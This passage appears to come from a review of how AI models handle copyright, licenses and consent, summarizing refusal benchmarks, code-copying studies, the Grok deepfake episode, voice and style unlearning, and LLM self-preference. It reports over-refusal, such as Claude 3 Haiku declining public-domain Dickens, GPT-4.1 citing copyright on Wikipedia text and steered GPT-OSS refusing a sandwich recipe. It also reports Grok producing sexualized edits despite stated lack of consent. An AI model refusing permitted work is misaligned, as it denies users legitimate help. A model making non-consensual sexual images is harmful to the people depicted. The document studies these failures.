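The information came from the weights. The names were random, so their letters did not indicate a group. When the researchers ran the same test on a model without the fine-tuning, the probe was correct 50% of the time, which is chance. It was also at chance when they had mixed all six groups together from the start.

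The trace faded with further training but did not disappear. After 30 more passes through all six groups in mixed order, a newly trained probe still distinguished the first group from the last about 63% of the time. Retraining on an earlier group moved its average to the most recent position, and training longer on a group moved it in the same direction, so the trace does not exactly record when the model trained on each group. Differences in the model's confidence explained only part of the effect, and the researchers do not know what causes the rest.

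A developer could in principle use such a trace to make a model respond to licenses. Suppose the developer removes the license notices and trains a model first on MIT code and then on GPL code. The model might retain a trace of when it learned each function, and further training might teach it to decline requests for functions from the second stage. A user's request would then need to contain only the function, not its license. This is compatible with the formal limit, because each function belongs to one stage and the weights would record which one. The method would not work for functions the model had never seen.

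The trace is hard to use for licenses because it reflects when and how much the model trained on something, not the terms on which the developer obtained it. It matches the license only if the developer sorts the training data by license, and developers usually shuffle their data.

The trace was also much weaker for individual examples than for people. In a separate experiment, the researchers put every person in both stages but used different questions in each. A probe identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and this signal disappeared after mixed training. A model might therefore retain information about a whole software project even when it loses information about a single file.

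If the date-conversion function appeared in both stages, the model would still respond to both employees the same way, and training on the second copy might make it treat the function as GPL code for both. A later change of license would leave the trace unchanged. The developer would also need license records to sort the code, and could use those same records to label each file. A label can reach the model intact, whereas the trace indicated the right stage only about four times in five, in a small model with just two possible stages.

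## What models go by when asked to respect copyright and licenses

Chat models refuse many requests to copy text, often citing copyright. A model might refuse because it has correctly identified the work as protected, or because the request contains a cue that often accompanies protected works, such as the © symbol. Researchers can distinguish these causes by changing either the work's copyright status or the cue while keeping everything else as similar as possible.

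### Protected and public-domain books

A model may copy little from protected books because it refuses those requests selectively, because it refuses every request for a quotation, or because it has memorized no book well enough to quote it. To separate these explanations, Mueller, Görge and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs and Memorization*, gave seven models the same requests about 20 popular books in copyright and 20 in the public domain. Typical requests were for a book's whole first chapter or the passage that introduces a character.

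The researchers counted only copied passages longer than 160 characters. Under certain conditions, German law presumes that quotations up to that length in online posts are lawful. The researchers then divided the average amount copied per protected book by the average per public-domain book. A ratio of 1 means a model copies equally from both kinds, and a ratio near 0 means it copies almost entirely from public-domain books.

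OpenGPT-X, a European model with 7 billion parameters, copied the least from protected books, an average of 0.3 characters per book. But it copied nothing above the threshold from public-domain books, so its low figure is not evidence that it respects copyright. GPT-4 copied the most from protected books, 775 characters per book, but it copied 33,034 per public-domain book. Its ratio of protected to public-domain copying, 0.023, was one of the best among the seven models. Llama 2 copied almost as much as GPT-4 from protected books (697 characters per book) but only 1,899 per public-domain book, a ratio of 0.367.

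The ratio can also be misleading. Alpaca, a small model, scored 0.022, about the same as GPT-4, although it rarely refused on copyright grounds and mostly invented passages or summarized the book. Mueller and colleagues think that excerpts from public-domain books are more common in training data, which would let a model quote them more often without taking copyright into account.

The researchers read a sample of each model's answers. GPT-4 refused about 18% of requests for public-domain books, and GPT-3.5 refused at least 35%. Some of GPT-4's answers gave the correct publication date of a public-domain book but described the book as still in copyright, so the model had part of the information it needed and failed to apply it.

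*SHIELD* (Liu, Sun et al., 2024) compared refusal rates on 50 best-selling books in copyright and 100 in the public domain. Half of the prompts asked for the first 100 words of a named book. The other half contained only a book's first 50 words, which a model might simply continue.

| Model | Refusals, protected books | Refusals, public-domain books | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% | 2% | 47 points |
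| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 3.5% | 6.5 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 4% | 1 point |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75% | 75% | 0 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 17% | −17 points |

Claude 3 Haiku refused public-domain books as often as protected ones, and in one case it declined to quote *A Tale of Two Cities*, which Dickens published in 1859. A test with only protected books would have missed these refusals and ranked Haiku first. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused only public-domain books.

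GPT-4o's 47-point gap shows that it was selective and, by the bound on selective refusal, that the requests contained a good deal of information about copyright status. Much of that information may have been the book's age, since Liu and colleagues drew public-domain titles from a list of the best books of the nineteenth century. Age is a useful guide because copyright expires, but it works best when the two groups are far apart in time. It would not help a model with a new novel that the author lets everyone copy, or with two P. G. Wodehouse books published on either side of the American public-domain cutoff.

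Liu and colleagues also tested 20 books that are in copyright in some countries and in the public domain in others. GPT-4o refused 80% of requests that named one of these books. The requests did not mention the user's country, so neither refusing nor complying would have been right for everyone. The researchers did not score the answers as right or wrong.

### Copyright notices

A notice such as "© 2019 Jane Smith. All rights reserved" is the most obvious cue that a work is in copyright. *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of such notices with 43,200 prompts. Each prompt combined a passage from a book, film script, news article or software manual with a request to repeat, extract part of, paraphrase or translate it. The passage came with its original notice, with only the words "All Rights Reserved", or with no notice.

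Removing a notice does not end copyright, so a model that correctly identified the works would have no reason to treat the three versions differently. Five of the six models treated them almost identically, but they complied with most requests in every version. The exception, GPT-4 Turbo, copied less when the passage said "All Rights Reserved", and slightly less again with the full original notice.

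In 2025, a separate team, Xu and colleagues, ran a larger test in the study that introduced CopyGuard. They showed 12 models that can read both text and images 100 book excerpts, 50 news articles, 50 song lyrics and 50 pieces of code documentation, all as images. Each work appeared in five versions. One had no notice, and the other four had either "All rights reserved" or the work's own notice, placed either in the image or in the accompanying text. The team paired each version with ten wordings of each of four tasks (repetition, extraction, paraphrasing and translation), for a total of 50,000 pairs of queries and content.

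The table gives average refusal rates across the four tasks for six of the models.

| Model | No notice | Own notice in the image | Own notice in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62% | 62% | 73% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22% | 29% | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7% | 20% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 1% | 1% | 4% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused clearly more often when a work carried a notice, but it still complied with most requests even when the notice was in the text. Notices affected the other models less, and three of the 12 refused slightly less often with the work's own notice than without one, whether the notice was in the image or in the text. GPT-4o refused more often when the notice was in the text but not when the same words were in the image, although the owner's rights are the same in both cases.

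These models date from early 2025 or before. Newer models are better at identifying authors, and they may well be better at identifying works and reading notices too. But even a model that never missed a notice could go wrong by relying on one, because a notice identifies the owner, and owners who let everyone copy their work also use notices. The MIT package carries the notice its license requires, so a model that refused to copy any code marked "Copyright" would refuse to copy the package's date-conversion function, which the employee may reuse.

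The same problem may affect the benchmark's scoring. Repeating any of its 250 works counts as a possible infringement, and those works include documentation from Hugging Face and PyPI, two sites that host a lot of openly licensed software. The 12 models refused requests about code documentation least often, which the study counts as their weakest result. If some of that documentation was openly licensed, the models were right to comply with requests for it.

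### Length, wording and fame

The type of request changed refusal rates far more than notices did. Without a notice, GPT-4o refused 91% of requests to repeat a passage, 53% to extract part of it, 95% to translate it and 8% to paraphrase it. GPT-4o mini refused 69% of requests to repeat a passage but 2% to extract part of it. All four tasks used the same works, so their copyright status cannot explain these differences.

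Part of the pattern is defensible, because the extraction requests typically asked for one sentence and the amount copied is a factor in fair use. But translating and paraphrasing both rework the whole passage, and the study treats both as possible infringements, yet GPT-4o almost always refused one and almost never refused the other.

Refusals also varied with how the user identified a work and what kind of work it was. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o refused 98% of requests that named a protected book and its author, but none of the prompts that supplied only the opening 50 words. Claude 3 Haiku refused 100% of the former and 50% of the latter. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 95% of requests for the lyrics of a named song but only 18% of requests for the start of a named book, although all the songs and books were in copyright.

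A famous title may itself be a cue, which would help explain why Haiku refused well-known old books as often as well-known new ones. The evidence for this is weaker than for notices or wording. Liu and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues both chose widely known works, so their results do not show how the same models would treat obscure works with the same status.

Small changes in the wording of a request affected copying even when the passage and the user's rights to it stayed the same. In the 2024 experiments on notices, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo copied less when the request included the word "copyrighted". Adding a warning not to follow instructions involving copyrighted content reduced copying further, and repeating the warning ten times reduced it further still.

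Words such as "verbatim" probably act as cues too, since they indicate that the user wants a copy. The requests for repetition in the CopyGuard benchmark include "repeat verbatim", "duplicate" and "echo". These requests differ in more than one word, so the results cannot isolate the effect of "verbatim". A rule based on the word could also easily miss requests for copies that don't use it, or block a scholar's request for a verbatim quotation from Dickens.

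Models sometimes cite copyright when refusing to reproduce text that anyone may copy. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked several models to reproduce 3,121 Wikipedia articles, putting the words "repeat after me" before each article's text. Wikipedia's license allows copying with attribution. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the articles and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. Some of GPT-4.1's refusals cited "length and copyright policies".

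GPT-4.1 most often gave length as its reason for refusing, but it did not apply a consistent limit. It refused to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China partly because of its length, yet in more than 380 instances it repeated a longer article. When the researchers shortened refused articles to their first 19,000 characters, the model accepted some and again rejected others as too long.

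The subject of an article may have influenced refusals more than the stated reasons suggest. GPT-4.1 refused most often when articles were about American political figures, especially Joe Biden. It also refused to repeat 173 articles in some rounds but repeated them in others, although the text and license of each article stayed the same. Dai and colleagues therefore do not treat a model's explanation as an account of what caused the refusal, and a refusal that mentions copyright is weak evidence that the model assessed the copyright.

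### A refusal switch inside one model

Because a model's explanations are unreliable, researchers have also looked at its activations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with a smaller model from DeepSeek. The researchers used a crosscoder, a tool that breaks the activations of two models into features, which are directions that often correspond to a recognizable concept or behavior. They reserved some features for each model to capture traits the other lacked. One of the features reserved for GPT-OSS-20B controlled refusals on copyright grounds. The researchers had not known about this difference between the models beforehand.

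They tested the feature by steering, which means adding its direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes an answer. When they subtracted the direction, GPT-OSS-20B tried to produce text it would normally refuse to provide. It usually invented the text instead of reciting the real work, and its writing became much less coherent. When they added the direction, the model began to refuse harmless requests. For example, it would not give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns.

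Jiralerspong and Bricken conclude that the feature controls the refusal and does not give access to the protected text. The sandwich recipe also shows that the model can refuse a request that involves no plausible protected work. Turning the feature up produces more refusals and turning it down produces fewer, but neither adds information about who owns a work or what the owner allows.

Steering alone does not rule out that the feature also carries the model's estimate of whether something is in copyright. If it does, raising that estimate might be what makes the model refuse the recipe. A more direct test would measure the feature, without steering, on matched passages from protected and public-domain books. If the feature responded equally to both, it would not be tracking copyright status. If it responded more to the protected books, researchers would still have to rule out cues such as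 the books' age, fame and copyright notices.

The sandwich refusal shows how over-refusal could arise, but it occurred under artificial steering, so it is not evidence that GPT-OSS-20B refuses recipes in ordinary use. Training that strengthens a general tendency to refuse on copyright grounds would reduce copying from protected books, and the model would score better on any test containing only those books.

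### Fine-tuning and looking up the status

In the CopyGuard study, Xu and colleagues compared an ordinary LLaVA model with one fine-tuned for copyright awareness. The fine-tuning produced this kind of over-refusal, with the model often rejecting whatever it received.

We would expect this result from the bound on selective refusal if the inputs contained few clues to status. But a training set with too few permitted examples could also cause it, even if the inputs contained good clues. The finding therefore shows that this kind of training can produce blanket refusal, but not that every kind of training must produce it.

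The team's alternative, CopyGuard, leaves the model's weights alone and looks up the status for each request:

1. Software reads the text in the image and searches it for a copyright notice. If it finds one, it treats the work as protected.
2. If there is no notice, the software searches the web to identify the work, and a second model with web access checks whether it is still in copyright.
3. Meanwhile, the original model judges whether the user is asking to redistribute the text or only, for example, to summarize it.
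4. If the work appears protected and the request appears risky, CopyGuard warns the model and suggests an alternative, such as a summary.

With this help, average refusal rates on works without a notice rose from 1% to 62% for Gemini 2.0 Pro, from 7% to 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 62% to 77% for GPT-4o. All 12 models refused at least 82% of requests to repeat a passage. But GPT-4o still refused only 37% of requests to paraphrase, and its refusal rate for translation requests fell from 95% to 87%. When a model complied with a request, either the software had failed to raise a warning or the model had complied despite receiving one.

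These figures come from protected works only, so a tool that refused everything would have scored 100%. The team therefore ran a test in which users made the same kinds of requests about works not in copyright, and another in which users made permitted requests about copyrighted works, such as asking for a summary or the author's name. Each test had 80 interactions. The reported results are for LLaVA-1.5 7B, which refused no requests in either test, with or without CopyGuard.

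Eighty interactions are too few to establish that mistakes are rare in everyday use. Even if the interactions were independent and typical, a tool that wrongly refused 3.7% of permitted requests would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 80. LLaVA-1.5 7B was also an easy test, because it seldom refuses anything on its own. A model such as GPT-4o, which already refuses most requests in the benchmark, would have been a harder test. The team also checked whether CopyGuard affected other abilities, and the 12 models' scores on four general benchmarks changed by at most 0.4 points.

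CopyGuard treats any copyright notice as proof of protection and skips the web search, a weakness that the test on permitted requests may not reveal. If a modern edition of *Moby-Dick* carries a publisher's notice for its new introduction, CopyGuard would treat Melville's text as protected too. Some models rely on the copyright symbol in the same way, but a developer can correct this more easily in software than in a model's weights, for instance by running the search every time.

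Other errors come from checking only the work, and not who the user is or where they are. In the SHIELD study, Liu and colleagues built a similar tool, which detects protected text and checks its status online. It raised GPT-4o's refusals from 49% to 100% on protected books. Refusals also rose to 100% on the 20 books that are out of copyright in some countries, so a user in one of those countries could not get the text. Novelists who wanted help translating their own books would get the same warning as strangers.

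### Copyleft code

For code, the risk is often that a model reproduces licensed work without being asked to. In *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025) took 7,347 Java methods (short named blocks of code) from popular GitHub projects with copyleft licenses. They gave ChatGPT's GPT-4 Turbo model only each method's opening line and description, and asked it to write five versions of the method. They then scored each version's similarity to the original with JPlag, a plagiarism detector. A score of 1 means that all of the code matches, and they treated scores above 0.7 as suspicious.

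For 3.35% of the methods, at least one of the five versions scored above 0.7. The share rose to 19.5% when the prompt also included the rest of the class, the larger block of code that contains the method. On a smaller set of methods prone to copying, even adding only trivial routines that read or change a stored value raised the share from 9.2% to 18.7%.

In this test, seeing the rest of a class mainly helped the model reproduce the project's code, though the same context could have helped it recognize a copyleft project and take more care. This complicates the view that context helps a model respect hidden properties. It also means that a programmer who accepts one copied method becomes more likely to receive another, because the first becomes part of the context.

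Colombo and colleagues also told the model to "not copy any known implementation" when writing about 230 methods that it had previously tended to copy, but similarity did not change significantly. The model may have been unable to tell which of its code came from memory. Models did no better than guessing when researchers prompted them directly to recognize their own training data. Copying did fall when the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random, was raised to its maximum. But this affects all code, whatever the license, and other studies have found that high temperatures can make code less accurate.

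The experiment included no permissively licensed code, so it has the same gap as a copyright test without public-domain books. It measures how often GPT-4 Turbo reproduces copyleft code, but not whether the model does so less often than with MIT-licensed code.

A close match also does not always show where code came from. One of the copied methods solves New Year Chaos, a popular programming exercise, and prints the message "Too chaotic". The exercise requires that message, and many programmers have published similar solutions. The model may have learned its answer from any number of these solutions, which have different licenses.

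Developers can instead check the code after the model has written it. LiCoEval, an early benchmark of license compliance, looks for similarities between generated code and the model's training data, but most users of commercial models have no access to that data. *CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the web rather than the training data. It works in a code editor alongside GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. A language model finds web pages that may contain similar code, and ordinary software compares the code on each page with Copilot's. The tool then shows the programmer the close matches and any license it can find.

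The comparison step is essential because most of the language model's links are poor. On 201 programming tasks, the model returned 541 links, and reviewers judged only 43 of them highly relevant. At its strictest setting, software that detects duplicated code kept only relevant links, but it often kept none. A simpler comparison of the wording let more links through, and at its loosest setting only 58% of the links it kept on one set of tasks were relevant. The researchers could not measure how many true sources the tool missed, because nobody has a complete list of them.

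The tool found a license for 240 of the 541 links, and reviewers judged 223 of those licenses correct (93%). Many of the remaining links led to blogs and tutorials that did not clearly state a license. When the tool was wrong, it had often given the license of a web page instead of the license of the code on it, a mistake people also make when they record dataset licenses.

Bifolco and colleagues stress that a match shows similarity but does not guarantee where the code came from. If a model trained on both copies of the date-conversion function writes it from memory, the output may not come from any single package. A search could still show the employee that an MIT version exists. The employee could then discard the model's output and copy the function and its notice from the MIT package, which gives the company a record of the code's source.

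## What models go by when asked to respect consent

Consent depends on what a particular person decided about a particular use, whereas copyright follows some general rules that a model can learn, such as how long protection lasts. A woman may let a friend post a photograph of her at the beach but not let a stranger edit it, or agree to appear in one advertisement and refuse the next. The photograph doesn't show any of these decisions, and it stays the same if she changes her mind.

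The European Union's AI Act makes consent just as specific. It now bans AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which requires "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent for that generation or manipulation", so consent to one image does not cover another.

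A license cannot replace a speaker's consent, because it covers only the recording. *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?* (2026) cloned voices from YouTube recordings that anyone may reuse under a Creative Commons license, but kept the cloned speech private because the speakers had not agreed to the cloning. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) restricts access to its cloned voices for the same reason.

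Suppose a singer and an impostor each upload the same ten-second recording of the singer and ask a model to clone the voice. The inputs are identical, so the model cannot treat the singer's request differently. A developer can block a broader category of requests that the model can detect, or check for consent before the model generates anything.

### Blocking sexualized images of real people

In late December 2025, the social media platform X added a button that let users edit images posted there, including other people's, with Grok, a chatbot made by xAI. By one estimate, Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images over the next two weeks, including more than 23,000 of children.

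On January 14, 2026, X announced that its Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in bikinis or other revealing clothes. X also blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). The Record reports that X promised zero tolerance for "non-consensual nudity" in the same announcement. The promise concerned consent, but the restrictions depended on whether the person was real, what they were wearing and where the user was.

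Regulators also ended up asking for a rule about content, although their laws concern consent. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation into X on January 12. British law requires platforms to take appropriate steps to keep users from seeing intimate images shared without consent, and Ofcom leaves platforms to decide which images are illegal. Ofcom called X's restrictions "a welcome development" but continued the investigation.

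*Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) gives the fullest reasoning. In it, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that making a sexualized deepfake, a realistic fake image of a person, requires that person's express consent. X and xAI had no process for obtaining consent and argued that users were responsible for it, but the commissioner disagreed. The commissioner accepted that verifying consent may be impractical on a general-purpose platform, but concluded that companies that cannot verify it must effectively prevent sexualized deepfakes.

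The commissioner also recommended suspending Grok's image generator until the companies could show that their safeguards worked. They declined, but agreed to annual outside audits.

The AI Act works similarly. Its ban refers to consent, but according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, providers can comply by building in adequate technical safeguards. The law also has a test for edits that depends on what the images show. As Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, altering an existing image does not count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of the person's intimate parts nor changes the nature of any sexual activity shown.

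A rule based on visible content blocks some harmless requests. A woman who wants to see herself in a swimsuit before buying it gets the same refusal as a stranger who has her photograph, and so does a swimwear company whose model has signed an agreement. Before the EU ban passed, AlgorithmWatch (2026), an organization that studies the social effects of automated systems, argued that it should exempt consensual images and images that show no real person. But whether a person is real can also be hidden, since a lifelike picture of an invented person can look just like a photograph.

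The same rule does not cover edits that leave people dressed. According to Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash*, paying subscribers could still change the color of someone's clothes or hair. The rule did not require them to ask that person. A rule about revealing clothing also would not stop someone from placing a colleague in a fake photograph of a political rally.

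Grok also continued to make some of the images that X had said it would prevent. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes a test by nine Reuters reporters, who gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked for sexualized or humiliating edits and made up stories in which the subjects had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. It usually produced the image even though the user had stated the lack of consent, so that it was no longer hidden.

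ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests, often citing consent. The article describes no matching requests in which the subject had agreed, so it doesn't show whether the models were responding to the stated lack of consent or would refuse all such edits.

X told the Canadian commissioner in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but did not say how many there had been before. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on xAI's platform.

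Blocking a whole category can still be the right choice when wrongly allowing an image does much more harm than wrongly blocking one. A deepfake victim may lose a job or face blackmail, while the swimsuit shopper is only inconvenienced. For sexual images of children, the AI Act's ban has no exception for consent, so a rule based on visible content matches the law closely, except for mistakes about age.

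### Checking consent before generation

OpenAI checked consent outside the model in Sora, a video app it launched in September 2025. Users who wanted to appear in videos first recorded a short video of themselves speaking. OpenAI used the recording to confirm their identity and capture their likeness. Users then chose who could use their likeness, and they could later withdraw permission or remove videos that included it.

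People who never enrolled had to rely on general blocks. At launch, OpenAI refused uploaded images of lifelike people and blocked depictions of living public figures who had not enrolled. In October 2025, it strengthened its safeguards after the actor Bryan Cranston's voice and likeness appeared in videos without his permission. It also paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request, and let representatives of recently deceased public figures opt out.

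Recognizing famous people matters most for text requests, because a model may have learned what a celebrity looks like. It has probably not learned what an unknown person looks like, so the greater risk to that person comes from an uploaded photograph. Blocking all uploads of real people protects unknown people without the software having to identify them, but it also stops users from uploading photographs of themselves.

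Voice-cloning services can check consent more or less strictly. The Turkish speech system in *Alania-2* (2026) offers instant clones to users who state that they have the speaker's consent. For a professional clone, the speaker must also read a text live, and software checks that the voice matches. The paper acknowledges that the user's statement is the only safeguard against misuse of instant clones.

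A live reading is much better evidence, since it shows the speaker took part. But it does not show that the speaker agreed to every sentence the clone will later say, so the service still needs a record of permitted uses and a way for the speaker to withdraw permission. A signed credential on the original recording would not provide either, because it records how the file was made.

### Training a model not to imitate listed voices

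A developer might instead let a model imitate anyone except people who have objected. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a speech model to do this. Their model, a version of Voicebox, can read a text aloud in the voice of a three-second sample. They chose ten speakers at random for it to stop imitating, and used a method called teacher-guided unlearning:

1. Give the original model a text without a voice sample, so that it reads the text in a random voice.
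2. Train a copy of the model to produce that random voice when it receives a sample from a listed speaker.
3. Continue to train the copy to imitate everyone else.

The researchers scored how closely the output matched the voice in the sample. On their scale, two real recordings of the same person average 0.66 and recordings of two different people average 0.09. The table includes their results and those of a later comparison, *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026), which used another speech model, F5-TTS.

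| Speech model and method | Listed speakers, before and after | Other speakers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Voicebox, retrained without the listed speakers | 0.708 → 0.687 | 0.649 → 0.643 |
| Voicebox, teacher-guided unlearning | 0.708 → 0.169 | 0.649 → 0.631 |
| F5-TTS, teacher-guided unlearning | 0.657 → 0.510 | 0.678 → 0.549 |
| F5-TTS, adjusted during generation | 0.657 → 0.477 | 0.678 → 0.678 |

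Leaving the ten speakers out of the training data made almost no difference, because the model can imitate voices it was not trained on. Teacher-guided unlearning worked well on Voicebox, and human listeners' ratings of the output's similarity to the listed speakers fell from 4.44 to 1.28 out of 5.

The method also distinguished between similar voices. Among samples from other speakers that scored above 0.40 for similarity to a listed speaker, the average match fell only from 0.637 to 0.622. Kim and colleagues still warn that protecting one person's voice could restrict other people who sound like them. They tested only ten listed speakers, and with a much longer list, more people would probably sound like someone on it.

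Teacher-guided unlearning was much less selective on F5-TTS. Similarity fell by 0.147 for the listed speakers and by 0.129 for everyone else, so most of the effect was a general loss of the ability to imitate voices. Lee and colleagues ran this comparison to test a competing method of their own, and someone more familiar with teacher-guided unlearning might have got better results from it.

Their alternative leaves the model's weights unchanged. The system keeps a list of opted-out voices, and when a user supplies one of them, it subtracts some of the activations that distinguish that speaker. This requires one recording of the speaker and no further training, whereas teacher-guided unlearning took 430 hours on two graphics processors. The method also works for people who were not in the training data, reducing the output's similarity to their voices from 0.668 to 0.488. The lower score still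 suggests considerable resemblance to the original speaker.

Because the method acts only on listed voices, Lee and colleagues assumed that scores for other speakers would not change and reused the original model's score for them. The test therefore does not show how often the system would mistake an unlisted speaker for a listed one.

Opt-outs in speech recognition have been only partly effective too. *Inference-Time Target Speaker Unlearning in LLM-Based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a method for omitting opted-out speakers' words from transcripts. The method reduced a measure of leaked rare words by 25.4% on one set of meeting recordings and 42.7% on another. Some words leaked even from segments where only opted-out people spoke.

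None of these methods determines whether a particular request has consent. If the singer joins the list and later wants to clone their own voice, perhaps before throat surgery, the model will treat their recording the same way it treats the impostor's. If the list is separate from the model, the developer can make an exception for a verified user or delete the entry, but an objection built into the weights requires another model or more training.

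### Erasing artists' styles

Developers can also try to remove an artist's style from an image model. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) tested five methods on Stable Diffusion, an open image model. They erased the styles of 15 artists, then asked for pictures in those styles and in the styles of similar artists. They used a classifier to check whether each picture matched the requested artist.

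| Method | Erased artist recognized | Similar artists recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| UCE | 21.1% | 61.0% |
| MACE | 20.2% | 49.2% |
| ESD | 15.1% | 40.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | 14.5% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.7% | 22.8% |

The methods that removed more of the erased artist's style also did more damage to the model's imitation of similar artists. UCE was the most selective, though the classifier still recognized the erased artist in about a fifth of the pictures. Receler removed the erased style most thoroughly, but recognition of similar artists fell by 46 points. In one example, erasing Hieronymus Bosch made the model worse at imitating Albrecht Altdorfer, another Renaissance painter. Honoring one artist's objection could therefore weaken the model's imitation of a similar artist who wants to be imitated.

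Styles may be hard to remove because the model does not store them in one place. In *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) compared erasing styles, objects and celebrities. They copied 16 components, one at a time, from an edited model into the original to measure how much each contributed to the erasure. The largest contributor accounted for 21% of the total for artists' styles, 26% for objects and 72% for celebrities. Erasing a style also spread slightly more of the damage to unrelated concepts than erasing an object did. Zhang and colleagues therefore suppress a style only while the model answers a request for it.

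### Lists and fame

These experiments all begin with a list. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) divided 200 artists into 100 to erase and 100 to keep, and each request named the artist. The model did not have to work out who had objected, because the list supplied that information. A real list would have to come from the people concerned or from a court, and a court's list might contain only one name. In July 2026, for example, British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI stop Grok from producing sexualized images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

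Without a list, a model told not to imitate people without permission is likely to go by fame, because it can apply the rule by name only to people it recognizes. Protection could therefore be very uneven. In the authorship tests, Claude Opus 5.5 named almost none of the authors it rated as unknown. Those tests concerned writing, so it is an inference that the same pattern holds for faces, voices and artistic styles.

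Fame does not indicate whether someone objects. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tests erasure on ten widely studied artists whose styles Stable Diffusion imitates well. They include Van Gogh, Rembrandt and Caravaggio, who died more than a century ago, as well as modern artists such as Kelly McKernan. Amara and colleagues likewise dropped concepts that image models struggled to draw. The results provide little evidence about artists whose styles a model can barely imitate. A request that only names such artists poses less risk to them, but a user can also upload their pictures as examples to copy, and a model that relies on fame would have no basis for refusing.

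## Whether training can stop a model reacting to a hidden property

Training a model to treat two groups of inputs alike is easier than training it to tell them apart, because equal treatment doesn't require any information about which group an input belongs to. The formal limit caps only how much refusal rates can differ between the groups, so it never rules out equal treatment.

The developer also needs labels only during training. Suppose a university wants its grading model to give an essay the same mark whether a person or an AI wrote the prose. Before training, the university can have an AI rewrite student essays without changing their arguments, and record which version is which. It then trains the model to give both versions the same mark. After training, the model can grade an essay without being told who wrote it.

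### An objective for equal treatment

Developers can build this aim into the loss by adding a penalty for unequal treatment. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) describes an early version for classifiers that should ignore which group of people a text mentions. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) writes the whole objective in this form:

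Σ ℓ(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

The first sum is the ordinary loss, which compares the model's output f(x) with the correct label y. The second sum is the penalty, where x′ is a matched version of x and g is the score from which the model computes its output. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose an essay has two versions that make the same argument, one by a student and one by an AI. Past graders gave the student's version 6 out of 10 and the AI's version 8. If the model gives them marks a and b, the squared error plus a penalty for marking them differently is (a − 6)² + (b − 8)² + λ|a − b|. The table shows the marks that minimize this total.

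| λ | Student's version | AI's version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 2 or more | 7 | 7 | 0 |

A large enough penalty makes the model give both versions of an essay the same mark, but it does not ensure that the mark is right. Both versions could get a 7 when the essay deserves a 6. A model that gave every essay a 7 would also avoid the penalty, though its ordinary loss would be high on essays that deserved a 3 or a 9.

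Consistency training uses the model's answer y to the prompt without the irrelevant cue as the reference. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes the loss as −Σ log p(y | x), summed over the versions x of the prompt that contain a cue. Irpan and colleagues introduced a variant that penalizes the squared distance between the model's activations with and without the cue, instead of comparing answers.

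Using a reference in training helps only if the reference is sound. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made models that already agreed too readily with users agree even more.

### Whether models recognize their own writing

The best-studied case is self-preference. Developers often use a language model to compare models' answers, and its verdicts are less useful if it favors its own. One explanation is that the model recognizes its own text, but researchers have disagreed about whether models can do this.

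Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could to some extent distinguish their own text from text by people and other models. The models that were better at this also preferred their own text more strongly.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found almost no such ability in ten later models. They collected 100 texts from each model at each of two lengths, then asked every model whether it had written each text. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82% on the shorter texts and 72% on the longer ones. When the models had to choose the writer from a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those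 models had written only 40% of the texts.

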